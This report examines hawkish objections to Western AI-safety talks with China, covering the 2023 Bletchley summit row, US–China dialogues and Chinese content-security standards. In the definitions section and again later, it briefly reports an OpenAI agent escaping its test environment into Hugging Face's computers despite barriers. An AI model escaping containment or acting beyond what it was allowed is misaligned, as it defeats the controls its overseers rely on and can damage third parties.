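# Hawkish objections to talking with China about catastrophic AI risk

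## The dispute and its terms

In October 2023 Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, urged her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to a summit on AI safety. She said Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" (Telecoms.com, *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, 2023). Days later Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, replied that the summit was "about ensuring the safety of our species" (City A.M., *UK minister*, 2023).

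Truss was talking about how the Chinese government uses AI, and Berry about what AI might do to everybody. Much the same disagreement has recurred since, first in London and then mostly in Washington, whenever a Western government or politician has proposed discussing the dangers of AI with Chinese officials or scientists. Most of the objectors are national-security conservatives, and many are China hawks, who favour pressure and restriction over accommodation with Beijing. They say that Beijing steals, breaks its word and scripts its delegates, objections that would apply to talks with China on almost any subject. An argument more specific to AI is that Chinese officials' idea of AI safety includes protecting the Communist Party from AI, so a Western government that joins them in a declaration on "AI safety" may be endorsing censorship.

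Supporters of talks base their case on where the technology is being developed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has called the United States and China the "AI superpowers", according to Semafor, though he insists that America leads. If a dangerous system is likely to come from one of these two countries, a safety arrangement that excludes either leaves a large gap.

### What the terms mean

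*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm. The harm could come through misuse, as when a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a biological weapon, or through a system that escapes control. Sunak named both dangers in a speech the week before the summit, and added that some experts think humanity will never lose control of AI. China discusses the subject too. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that some leading Western scientists had warned of such risks for many years, and that Chinese discussion of AI safety had shifted significantly in the previous two years.

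*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The extreme case, in which nobody can ever do so again, is hypothetical, but smaller failures of the same type have happened. Mint's *AI race* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) broke out of the company's test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That is far from what Sunak described, but the system did something that its makers had not asked for and had put barriers in place to prevent.

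*Regime security* is the protection of Communist Party rule, which Chinese official texts call "political security". In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay that listed a threat to the security of the political regime among six principal risks from AI (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen worried, among other things, that hostile forces would use AI to invent political rumours. A chatbot that writes a damaging story about the leadership is therefore a danger in his sense even if it works perfectly and does what its user wants.

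The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which English speakers tend to use for protection against accidents, and "security", which they tend to use for protection against enemies. Chinese speakers use it for food safety and national security alike. A Chinese phrase about the *anquan* of AI can therefore refer to loss of control over an AI system, hacking or political dissent, and readers have to work out from context which is meant. This ambiguity is an ordinary feature of the language, not a sign of bad faith, but it means that two delegations can sign the same sentence and understand it differently.

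*Content security* means controls that stop an AI system from producing politically forbidden or otherwise unlawful output. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes Chinese standards, in effect since November 2025, that include a test of whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. A model could pass that test and still help somebody make nerve gas, or fail it and be harmless by the standards Sunak had in mind.

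*Official talks*, or Track 1, are meetings between governments, such as the talks on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* (2026) argues that the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while the Chinese saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had been. A hawk could read this as a sign that Beijing cares more about holding talks than about what they cover.

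*Unofficial talks*, or Track 2, involve scientists, former officials or companies who have no authority to commit a government. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that takes part. Diplomats call meetings that mix official and unofficial participants Track 1.5. Chinese government agencies, think tanks and the Asia Society attended one in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

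*Export controls*, in this dispute, are US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could obtain in November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia, and that they needed a licence to buy it. The controls come up in arguments about safety talks because hawks suspect that Beijing will ask Washington to loosen them in return for cooperation.

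### The objection, claim by claim

Critics seldom set out their whole case in order. Put together from what different people have said, it has five claims.

1. **Beijing's idea of AI safety includes the security of Party rule.** Truss's phrase about state control is the blunt version. China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, reached a more careful one by comparing the content tests with the safety commitments that 17 Chinese AI companies had signed in December 2024. Ten of those companies had contributed to the tests. China Media Project concluded that Chinese "AI safety and security" is a Party-led effort that puts political security first.

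2. **Engagement gives that meaning standing.** Critics are here describing *legitimation*: by taking part in a forum, a government makes its aims or definitions more acceptable to others. Once Western ministers have signed a text on "AI safety" with Beijing, Chinese officials can cite it at home and abroad as agreement with their own use of the phrase. Three analysts for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), supplied a related premise. They argued that the definition of AI safety current in Silicon Valley leaves out abuse by governments, although the Party already uses generative AI to deepen its repression.

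3. **Beijing uses talks to gain technology and concessions.** Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told Semafor in May 2026 that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. The concession that hawks fear most is a relaxation of export controls.

4. **Beijing will not keep its promises.** Truss wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, and blamed its attitude to international law, as The Independent reported.

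5. **Chinese scientists cannot speak freely.** Before two Chinese experts spoke at an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, Fox News pointed out that one of them, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, chairs a committee on AI governance under the patronage of China's science ministry. Western listeners, on this view, think that they are hearing a colleague when they are hearing the state.

Supporters of talks reply that both governments have reason to fear losing control of AI, since a system that escapes control in one country can harm people in the other. They argue that the two sides can discuss this danger without trusting each other or agreeing about censorship, as long as each learns what the other fears and what it is doing about it.

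Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that success would not mean trusting Beijing. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont warned at a Capitol event he hosted that continued competition could lead humanity to "lose control" of AI, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* (2026).

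Neither of them needs to deny that Beijing wants to protect the Party. In *What the West Has Not Understood About AI Safety in China* (2026), Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, acknowledges that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese regulation of AI, and adds that Chinese documents also discuss catastrophic loss of control. The two camps can therefore agree on the first claim in its modest form, that regime security is *part* of what Beijing means. They disagree over whether it is all Beijing cares about, and over whether a Western government can discuss one part without endorsing the rest. Critics also fairly question what Chinese concern amounts to in practice. Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down AI development as "fearmongering" in September 2026, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) by the Special Competitive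 Studies Project, an American policy group. President Trump rejected those calls too.

### Who objects, and on what grounds

Only the first two claims, about the meaning of safety and the standing that talks confer, concern regime security. Many critics barely mention it and base their objections on theft, broken promises and scientists who answer to the state. People were making these complaints about Beijing long before anyone proposed an AI summit. Truss made both sets of arguments in one letter. Blumenthal, in his remarks to Semafor, mentioned only theft and trust.

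Blumenthal also shows that some critics are not conservatives, and support for talks does not divide neatly by party either. James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, backed the Trump administration's plan for a dialogue because he wanted "some kind of international agreement" between the two countries. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey and a former diplomat, said he was open to it but wanted details. Bessent evidently objects to some conversations with China and not to others. He criticised Sanders for including scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), but within five months he was working with Chinese officials on a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

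Some of the objections have remedies and others hardly do, so it matters which one a critic relies on. If the worry is theft, the hosts can keep technical secrets off the agenda. Before Bletchley, Berry said Britain would not discuss innovations there that it would share only with allies. If the worry is broken promises, the two sides can avoid making any. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that would involve no negotiation and leave out export controls. The complaint about promises also has little force against unofficial talks, since a professor cannot bind a government, but the complaint about free speech applies to those talks most. Legitimation is harder to remedy. A host can watch the wording of a joint statement, but if the harm lies in treating Beijing as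 a partner on safety, even a short, careful meeting does some of that harm.

### The forums in dispute

- **October 2019 onwards:** scientists' dialogues, among them the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings and, from 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invites China.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
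- **29 April 2026:** Sanders convenes American, Canadian and Chinese experts for a panel at the US Capitol; the Chinese speakers join online.
- **May 2026 onwards:** Trump and Xi Jinping agree on an official US–China dialogue on AI, which first meets in September.

No official AI dialogue followed the Geneva meeting for two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, of the same Tsinghua centre, identifies that meeting as the last such dialogue before Trump's visit. Scientists stayed in contact. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay in a student competition, argues that joint research on AI governance grew while government cooperation broke down. For much of that time, then, critics of American contact with China on AI risk had mainly unofficial meetings to object to.

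Official talks resumed through trade policy. China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Party newspaper. The Geneva talks had taken place outside that mechanism. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with another meeting by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed that meeting as due. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. They did not put the agreement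 in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so anyone who doubts that Beijing keeps its promises has no text to check.

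## The row over inviting China to Bletchley in 2023

The first MPs to press Rishi Sunak about China's place at his AI summit wanted him to invite the country. He announced the event in June 2023, and Downing Street said only "like-minded" countries would attend, which seemed to rule China out. The Independent reported that senior Conservatives urged him that month to include China. In August Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons business and trade committee, argued that China "ought to be" there, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK’s AI summit, says Labour’s Darren Jones*.

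Jones expected tension between China and the United States to keep military AI off the agenda. He also doubted that Washington would accept an international regulator with real powers, especially while Americans feared that China would "just do what it wants anyway". He instead proposed a club of the most advanced AI nations, modelled on the G7, with China and the technology companies as members.

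One argument for inviting China was that it would probably remain excluded from bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, and that its AI policy might be open to outside influence only for a while. The argument appears in GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which collects experts' suggestions for the event.

### An invitation in the middle of a spy case

James Cleverly went to Beijing at the end of August, the first British foreign secretary to visit in five years. Within two weeks news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* (Heren, 2023) reported that the researcher said he was innocent and that Beijing called the allegations a "witch-hunt". Sunak complained to the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, about interference in British democracy. Some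 Conservative backbenchers wanted him to go further and formally classify China as a "threat", as Truss had been preparing to do when she lost office, but he preferred the term "epoch-defining challenge".

On 18 September the state-run newspaper China Daily complained that Britain meant to have China present only "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines, while "like-minded" countries took the decisions. China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) blamed an objection from Washington but quoted no American official. However, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Sunak had "presumably" secured American consent. Neither offered evidence, so Washington's private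 view remains uncertain. In public the Americans accepted China's presence. Vice-President Kamala Harris came to Bletchley, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the opening stage with the Chinese delegate.

Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, saying that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded "one of the leading nations in AI tech". When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman called China "an authoritarian country" and "a significant challenge", and said that Britain should engage only when this served the British public (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*).

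That day a parliamentarian also tabled a written question asking what assessment the government had made of the invitation's impact on national security. Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, answered four weeks later. He repeated Cleverly's reasoning and added that the summit would cover misuse of AI for biological and cyber attacks (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023). He did not describe any assessment, or any precautions Britain was taking against theft or espionage.

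### What Truss wrote

Truss published her letter on 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech on AI risk and six days before the summit opened. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes most of the letter's argument, which combines several objections.

Truss made the regime-security point in a single sentence, writing that Beijing had a "fundamentally different attitude" to AI from the West's and saw the technology as an instrument of state control and "a tool for national security". This describes what the Chinese government wants AI for, but doesn't make the later argument about what Beijing means by "safety" and how a joint text would affect that meaning. She came closest to that argument when she objected to welcoming representatives of a state that had "used and abused technology" to oppress millions. But that is an objection to inviting China, and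 would apply equally to a summit on telecoms.

Truss's Huawei argument concerned the British government's order in July 2020 to remove the Chinese company's equipment from the country's 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her as writing that "these and other concerns" had weighed heavily in that decision, and that ministers should have applied the same caution to Bletchley. The comparison is weak. According to the House of Lords Library, the government acted on advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and the equipment was inside a network on which the whole country would depend. Two days of discussion gave a Chinese delegation no comparable access. Oliver Dowden, the minister who had announced the Huawei decision, defended the invitation as deputy prime minister in 2023, as did Martin, who had run the centre.

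She predicted that China would not keep to anything agreed at the summit, and wrote to Sunak, "I am therefore requesting that you reconsider the invitation". She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). She did not ask him to impose conditions on the Chinese delegation or to narrow the agenda.

The letter's conclusion rests most directly on a prediction about Chinese behaviour, which later events could in principle check. Its sentence about state control is much harder to check against events, because almost everyone involved already accepted it, including Sunak's spokesman, who called China authoritarian. Truss and the government disagreed about whether state control was a reason to keep China out.

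### Duncan Smith and the charge of weakness

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had been objecting for longer. Beijing had imposed sanctions on him and eight other British citizens in 2021. He said in Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023) on 11 September, eight days before Cleverly's announcement, that China should not attend. According to HuffPost UK, he told the Daily Mail around the same time that China was not part of the "free world" and was "a threat", and that until Britain woke up to this, engagement "only makes us look weak". *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that he found the invitation "astonishing" and thought the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement".

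None of these remarks is about legitimation or about AI in particular. Duncan Smith was talking about how Britain would appear to Beijing. He had made the same complaint in August about Cleverly's trip, saying that China saw the UK as "soft and weak", according to LBC's *'We are a country that believes in the rule of law'* (2023).

After Cleverly's visit, Duncan Smith told PoliticsHome that he had no "problem" with engagement but wanted it "from a position of strength", by which he meant telling Beijing to stop its hostile activity and taking action to block it. On that view the invitation came too early, because Britain had not yet imposed any consequences on Beijing. Sunak could point to his complaint to Li in Delhi, but Duncan Smith wanted much more than that.

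There is a little evidence of how the Chinese state press saw the matter, and it does not much support Duncan Smith's claim that the invitation signalled weakness. China Daily did mock Sunak's government as weak, calling its lack of autonomy "pathetically self-evident", but it did so because it thought London was bowing to Washington and to its own hawks. It told Sunak to "show some backbone" by inviting China fully. On 31 October, Zhang (2023) answered Duncan Smith directly in the same newspaper, writing in *AI summit not a tool to dictate high-tech rules* that Britain "cannot be faulted" for the invitation. However, a state newspaper would hardly tell Britain that inviting China had been a sign of weakness, and none of this shows what Chinese leaders thought.

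Some Conservative MPs accused the government of "failing to think long term" about China. But Bob Seely, who sat on the foreign affairs committee and had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news". He acknowledged the risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but did not want to shut China out before the conversation had begun.

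Seely also gave the row's most concrete account of how AI could entrench dictatorships. In the worst case, he said, bad rulers would use AI to analyse dissent before it happened and make opposition impossible. He expected open and closed societies to compete for the countries in between, such as India and those of the Middle East and South America, and evidently saw this competition as a reason to invite China. He shared Truss's fear of AI as a tool of dictatorship but drew the opposite conclusion about the summit.

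### How ministers replied

Sunak answered in his speech of 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He described the invitation as "very consistent" with British foreign policy, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). That policy was to protect British institutions, align with partners, and engage where doing so served the national interest. By the government's account, inviting China to Bletchley was therefore consistent with keeping Huawei out of 5G.

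Cleverly had defended the invitation as a way to protect the public, while Dowden spoke mostly about practicalities. Dowden told the BBC that China had accepted and that ministers expected it to come, but that they would "wait and see who actually turns up". On the summit's first day, he told Bloomberg TV that China might miss some sessions because they were for like-minded countries working together, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join".

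Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), the AI minister, came closest to addressing the difference in outlook that worried Truss. He told City A.M. that there could not be "a Chinese method" of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world, because "that would not be safe". This argument works for dangers that cross borders, such as a model that might help someone make a weapon. It is weaker for rules on what a chatbot may say about the leadership in Beijing, where a Chinese method already existed and Britain did not want to adopt it. Berry did not distinguish between the two. His promise to keep innovations off the agenda dealt with theft, but no minister explained how Britain would keep a shared commitment to "safety" from covering censorship too.

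### Which sessions China joined

China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, led the delegation. It also included foreign ministry officials and representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *China's Vice Science and Technology Minister Attends UK AI Security Summit* in The Mainstream, a minor outlet citing media reports. The table shows what China did at each stage.

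| Session or document | China's part |
|---|---|
| Opening plenary, 1 November | Wu spoke, on a stage with Raimondo |
| Roundtables, 1 November | The delegation took part in the discussions, by Xinhua's account |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Signed |
| State of the Science report | Welcomed, with all the other countries present |
| Ministerial meetings, 2 November | Wu attended one, by his ministry's account; Britain would not comment |
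| Safety-testing statement, 2 November | Not among the participants |

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Declaration. Counts of 29 in some news reports include the EU. The signatories affirmed that people should develop and use AI in a way that is "safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and agreed to work together to identify the risks. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records that Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, listed human rights, transparency and privacy among the points of agreement.

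China's part in the second day is less clear. Britain had planned to reserve that day for like-minded countries, and Wu appeared neither on the British list of participants nor in the group photograph. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), his ministry announced the next day that he had attended a ministerial meeting. There were three ministerial roundtables on the second day, besides the session that Sunak chaired. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) names the roundtables' British chairs and summarises the discussions, but it does not list the countries in each room, and the Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British. Wu may have sat in on a general discussion, or he may have been closer to the leaders' session than Britain wished to admit.

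The testing statement matters more because it was the summit's most practical result. Its participants planned for governments to help test the next generation of AI models before and after release, for dangers including threats to national security. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and ten companies. China is not among them, but neither are seventeen other signatories of the Declaration, so its absence alone does not show that it was singled out. Reuters wrote that China "did not back" the agreement, and the Chinese ministry declined to answer when Reuters asked why. The British documents do not show whether ministers offered Wu the text and he refused it, or whether, as Dowden's remark suggests, they never meant him to see it.

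Keeping China out of the testing plan answered part of the critics' case. Governments and companies that test models together might share knowledge about how to probe them for dangerous abilities, which a rival could misuse. By limiting the plan to allies and friendly states, Britain in effect agreed with Truss that it could not trust Beijing with everything. But this meant the summit's most concrete plan excluded the country that ministers had called indispensable to any serious strategy.

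China used its time on stage to promote its own agenda. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), its delegates promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier, and called for developing countries to have a larger say. Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had a right to develop AI. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as a reference to American limits on chip sales.

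The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists Xi's initiative among useful efforts elsewhere, alongside a South Korean proposal and the African Union's plans for an AI strategy. This is a small example of what critics mean by legitimation, though a passing reference in a long list falls short of an endorsement. This report later discusses the claim that the Declaration's own wording resembles Chinese texts.

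### The predictions and the year that followed

On the second day, Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China at all and that others had thought it would never agree to anything. "Both were wrong", he said, according to Reuters. A week later Donelan told the Commons that sceptics had said China would not come, then that it would not sign, then that it would not agree to go on collaborating, and that it had done all three. She acknowledged "very real concerns and grievances" among MPs on both sides of the House. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, praised her for getting the United States, the EU and China to agree a text. Matt Rodda, who replied for Labour, questioned her about computing power and legislation but did not object to China's presence.

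These rebuttals did not address Truss's prediction, which was that China would not keep to what it signed. She had not predicted that China would stay away or refuse to sign. Some of the public doubt about attendance had come from the government itself, when Sunak said that he could not be sure "with 100 per cent certainty" that China would turn up. China had signed only eight days earlier, so it was too soon to tell whether Truss was right. Nor did the signature answer Duncan Smith, who objected to the invitation whatever came of it.

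It is hard to say what would count as breaking the Declaration. Martin, who thought the summit a success, described the text as "thin on detail" and wrote that Bletchley was never going to produce a legally binding agreement. A country could do almost nothing for a year and still comply with the promise to cooperate on understanding risk. Truss's prediction is nearly impossible to confirm or refute on the safety clauses, partly because Britain asked so little of the signatories.

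The human-rights language gives critics a better case. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China was using its advanced computer vision work for domestic surveillance, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values that they sign up to" in international agreements. He said this two days after Wu signed, about a practice that long predated the summit. His remark is evidence that the promise changed nothing Beijing was already doing, which is close to what Truss expected, but not that China abandoned a new promise. The signatories also set no standard for surveillance, and nobody in London had presented the summit as a way to restrain it.

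The evidence on cooperation from the following year is indirect. Britain and South Korea hosted a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. UK Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records a British minister saying that it had "built on the legacy" of Bletchley. Chinese and American officials also met in Geneva that May, and the seventeen Chinese companies signed their safety commitments in December. Both steps fit the Declaration's aims, but neither clearly resulted from it, since the Geneva talks were part of American diplomacy with Beijing and the companies' pledges were a domestic exercise.

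*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) came out almost a year after the summit, as the new Labour foreign secretary, David Lammy, set off for Beijing. Singer called AI safety "one of the few windows" for cooperation between the two countries and urged Lammy to use it, which suggests that Britain itself had so far gained little from inviting China.

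## What Chinese rules mean by AI safety

Critics claim that Chinese officials count the Party's hold on power as part of AI safety. This is easier to check than Truss's complaint about what Beijing does with AI, because Chinese regulators publish lists of the dangers that developers should guard against. Some of these lists are legally binding and others are only advisory. Catastrophic risks appear almost entirely in the advisory lists.

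### Political security in Chinese law

Xi Jinping set out an "overall national security outlook" in April 2014, at the first meeting of the National Security Commission, and the National Security Law of 2015 codified it. Article 3 of the law makes the security of the people the purpose of national security work, political security its root and economic security its foundation, so officials can and do say that the people come first. But the law also commits the state to upholding the Party's leadership and punishing incitement to subversion, and official doctrine treats Party rule as the condition of every other kind of security. Official lists of the fields the doctrine covers have since grown to about twenty, including AI.

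The ranking affects AI rules mainly through the Party's concern with what people read. Ludovica Meacci and Pia Hüsch of RUSI, a London defence think tank, argued in *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI* that the Party's political security depends on its ability to control information at home, so its regulation of machine-written text is unsurprising.

The choice of regulator also affects which risks the rules cover. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which has led on AI rules, polices the internet, and China Media Project places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the agency guided the drafting of China's main advisory document on AI risk. It also supervises the two bodies that published the document, the national computer emergency response team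 and TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. An agency that spends much of its time on online speech therefore has great influence over what AI developers must test for. A health or nuclear regulator would probably have started with other dangers.

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Beijing has followed the same order with AI as it did with the internet, which he sums up as "control, harness, govern". In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview published as Trump's summit with Xi began in May 2026, he said the control phase for AI ran from 2021 to 2023. Regulators dealt with recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI, each because of its effect on information. Once they felt safe, they pushed AI into factories and hospitals. They have only just begun to regulate wider social effects, for example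 with rules in April 2026 on chatbots that imitate people.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

In July 2023, the regulator and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, which are binding and took effect that August. Providers must ensure that generated content follows "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues, and does not incite people to subvert state power. Meacci and Hüsch point out that the same rules require companies to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect personal data, which are familiar concerns in Europe.

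The measures apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion or social mobilisation attributes", meaning that it can influence or organise people. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act identifies the riskiest general models partly by how much computing went into training them.

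The 2023 measures leave a gap for catastrophic risk because they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. A dangerous system may do damage before its release. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, for example, escaped from a test environment. A similar accident with an unreleased Chinese model would fall outside the measures, although China's hacking laws might still apply.

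### How a developer tests a model

Technical standards give the details. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that an early draft of the main standard was a supporting document for the measures, and that the draft's list of prohibited content largely followed China's existing rules on online content. Much of what the standard means by safety therefore predates chatbots.

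China Media Project dates the finished standards to March 2025. The main one, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), carries an issue date of 25 April and took effect on 1 November. About forty organisations drafted it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. An annex lists 31 safety risks, and the tests work like this:

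1. **Training data.** Before collecting from a source such as a website, the developer samples it, and must leave it alone if more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer samples again after collection and filters what remains. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, and at least 96 per cent must be clean.
2. **Keywords.** The developer keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspect words and updates it every week.
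3. **Test questions.** The developer writes at least 2,000 questions meant to provoke bad answers, covering all 31 risks, and refreshes them monthly. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of its answers must contain none of the risks.
4. **Refusals.** The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors try 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

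The rules limit how often a model can refuse to answer. The questions it must answer include ones on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The model has to discuss the political system within the permitted limits, which takes more than a blocklist.

A 90 per cent pass rate also suggests that the drafters were thinking of dangers like rude or defamatory answers, where a few failures among many conversations do limited damage. It would be an unreasonable target for blocking instructions on making a nerve agent, because one good answer could be enough.

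Developers can do much of the testing themselves, and the standard offers the same methods to regulators and outside evaluators for reference. The letters GB/T in its number mark it as a recommended national standard, not a mandatory one. But according to China Media Project, a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration, and meet the agency's standards, before legally launching it in China. That makes the recommendation close to a condition of doing business. However, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted how far Beijing could enforce the stricter clauses, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

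### Sorting the 31 risks

The risks in the annex to this standard can be counted in three categories. "Political content" covers risks to the state or the Party from speech. "Ordinary harm" covers damage to people or businesses of a kind that most governments regulate. "Catastrophic harm" covers help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Group of risks in the standard | Total | Political content | Ordinary harm | Catastrophic harm |
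|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 3 (or 6) | 5 (or 2) | 0 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **All** | **31** | **3 (or 6)** | **28 (or 25)** | **0** |

Three risks are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the national image; and encouraging separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. The figures in brackets also include three risks that officials can interpret broadly: promoting terrorism or extremism, spreading "false and harmful information", and anything else the law prohibits. The other two risks in that group are ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography.

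By number, political content makes up between a tenth and a fifth of the list. Most of the rest would be unremarkable in a European company's acceptable use policy, so the standard covers more than censorship.

The rules do not treat the groups equally, though. They list political content first. The keyword library needs at least 200 words for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each type of discrimination, but need not cover commercial or personal harms. Developers must write at least 50 test questions for each core-values or discrimination risk, and at least 20 for each of the others.

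None of the 31 risks involves weapons or a system that escapes control. A conscientious tester could include a question about explosives under terrorism or harm to health, but testers don't have to ask about pathogens. The list also leaves out what the state itself might do with AI, which is what worried Truss.

The count is limited evidence of Beijing's concerns, because this standard covers the training data and output of services that people talk to, and its drafters had little reason to discuss runaway systems. The omission does show that a company can satisfy China's most detailed tests without looking for catastrophic risk, but Beijing might still worry about such risks and deal with them elsewhere.

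The drafters' own English title uses "security requirements", but the Georgetown translators mostly wrote "safety" because they judged the text to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. Neither word quite fits the text's rule against harming the national image.

### Two arguments that safety means control

Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, goes further and argues that these standards encode the Party's existing control of information in the name of safety. He was answering Westerners who thought that the two countries' ideas were converging, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had written that China cares about "the same safety risks as us".

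His most striking evidence is a set of sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped to write. Its makers marketed the set as a supplement to the standard. The human-rights question described earlier comes from this set, not from the standard itself. Other questions treat Taiwan's move to democracy as a threat to national unity, and suggest that academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism or extremism. The set shows how at least some insiders read vague phrases such as "social stability", but not that every company uses it.

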